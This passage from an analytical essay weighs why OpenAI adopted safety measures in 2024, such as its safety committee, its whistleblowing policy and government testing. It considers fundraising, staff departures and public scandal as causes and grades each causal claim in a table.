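The main rival explanation is that OpenAI needed to raise money. Ten days after the announcement, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $150 billion, nearly twice its valuation in the spring, and planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In October, according to SuperSummary, investors obtained the right to demand their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

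OpenAI was about to weaken its nonprofit's control, so it had a good reason to set up another body that could vouch for safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were likely to ask what would replace that control, and a year later they made the committee central to their terms.

Nobody involved has publicly said that the directors had this in mind. The committee's later usefulness doesn't prove it either, since the attorneys general could have built on any safety body that existed by then. Investors would have liked to see OpenAI settle its disputes with regulators, but a committee that can delay products would be an odd way to attract them, because delays could reduce the profits they were buying a share of.

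### Departures that brought no measure

Losing safety researchers does not seem to have been enough on its own to make OpenAI adopt new checks on itself, since the company announced no new safeguard in response to the departures of February and April 2024. The people who left in those months were less senior than Sutskever and Leike, and most of the public had not heard of them at the time.

The departures later in the year are a harder test of whether departures caused the measures, because they included Murati, the chief technology officer, and Weng, the head of safety research. OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness team and did not announce a new body to take over its work. At the end of the year, the company set out its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, mainly to help it raise money.

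The only new measure in those months was the whistleblowing policy that OpenAI published in October. Although its timing fits the departures, its contents much more closely match the open letter, the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the letters from senators, all of which had raised whistleblowing by the beginning of August, before Murati left. None of the people who left in the autumn is known to have asked for the policy.

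The comparison is imperfect because most of the people who left in the autumn gave friendly or neutral reasons, so OpenAI had less criticism to answer. It also had an independent committee by then and could hardly have announced another. Still, OpenAI added no new checks after the winter and autumn departures, which involved no scandal, but adopted two measures in two weeks when people left amid a scandal in May. This suggests that the publicity did more to prompt the measures than the departures themselves, although three episodes are too few to be sure.

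### How strong is each claim?

The grades below apply to specific causal claims. An objection may be a reason to think a grade is too high or too low.

| Claim | Grade | Best objection to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the exit agreements led OpenAI to release former staff | Documented | OpenAI said it had found the problem weeks before Vox did |
| Anger among current staff made the release broader than Altman's first offer | Probable | The leaked documents came out on the day of the staff meeting and might have been enough |
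| The resignations led to the release by drawing attention to the silence of leavers | Probable | Kokotajlo had already refused to sign, so a reporter might have found the terms anyway |
| The uproar of May affected when OpenAI formed the committee | Probable | The board may have planned it since March and waited for the new model |
| OpenAI would not have formed a committee at all without the resignations | Possible | Too low, perhaps: of the two May measures, only the committee addresses what Leike complained about |
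| The Seoul commitments led to the committee | Possible | Too high, perhaps: other signatories formed no such committee |
| The resignations led OpenAI to accept government testing | Unsupported | The senators who asked for testing had read about the resignations |
| The senators' letter affected when Altman announced the testing talks | Probable | The talks may have been close enough to an agreement to announce anyway |
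| SB 1047 encouraged OpenAI to sign the testing agreement | Possible | Anthropic signed too, with a different position on the bill |
| Criticism of the insiders led OpenAI to remove them from the committee | Probable | A board preparing to restructure the company might have removed them without it |
| The funding round and restructuring led to the independent committee | Possible | Too low, perhaps: giving up nonprofit control was the largest change OpenAI was planning |
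| The resignations led to the independent committee | Possible | The claim depends on the unproven link between the resignations and the first committee |

The grades for the first committee are the most likely to change if the board's records become public. A draft proposal from April would show that the idea came before the resignations. If the records instead showed that the directors first discussed the committee in the week after Leike's posts, the case that his departure caused it would be much stronger, and OpenAI's remark about its new model would look more like a pretext than the real reason.
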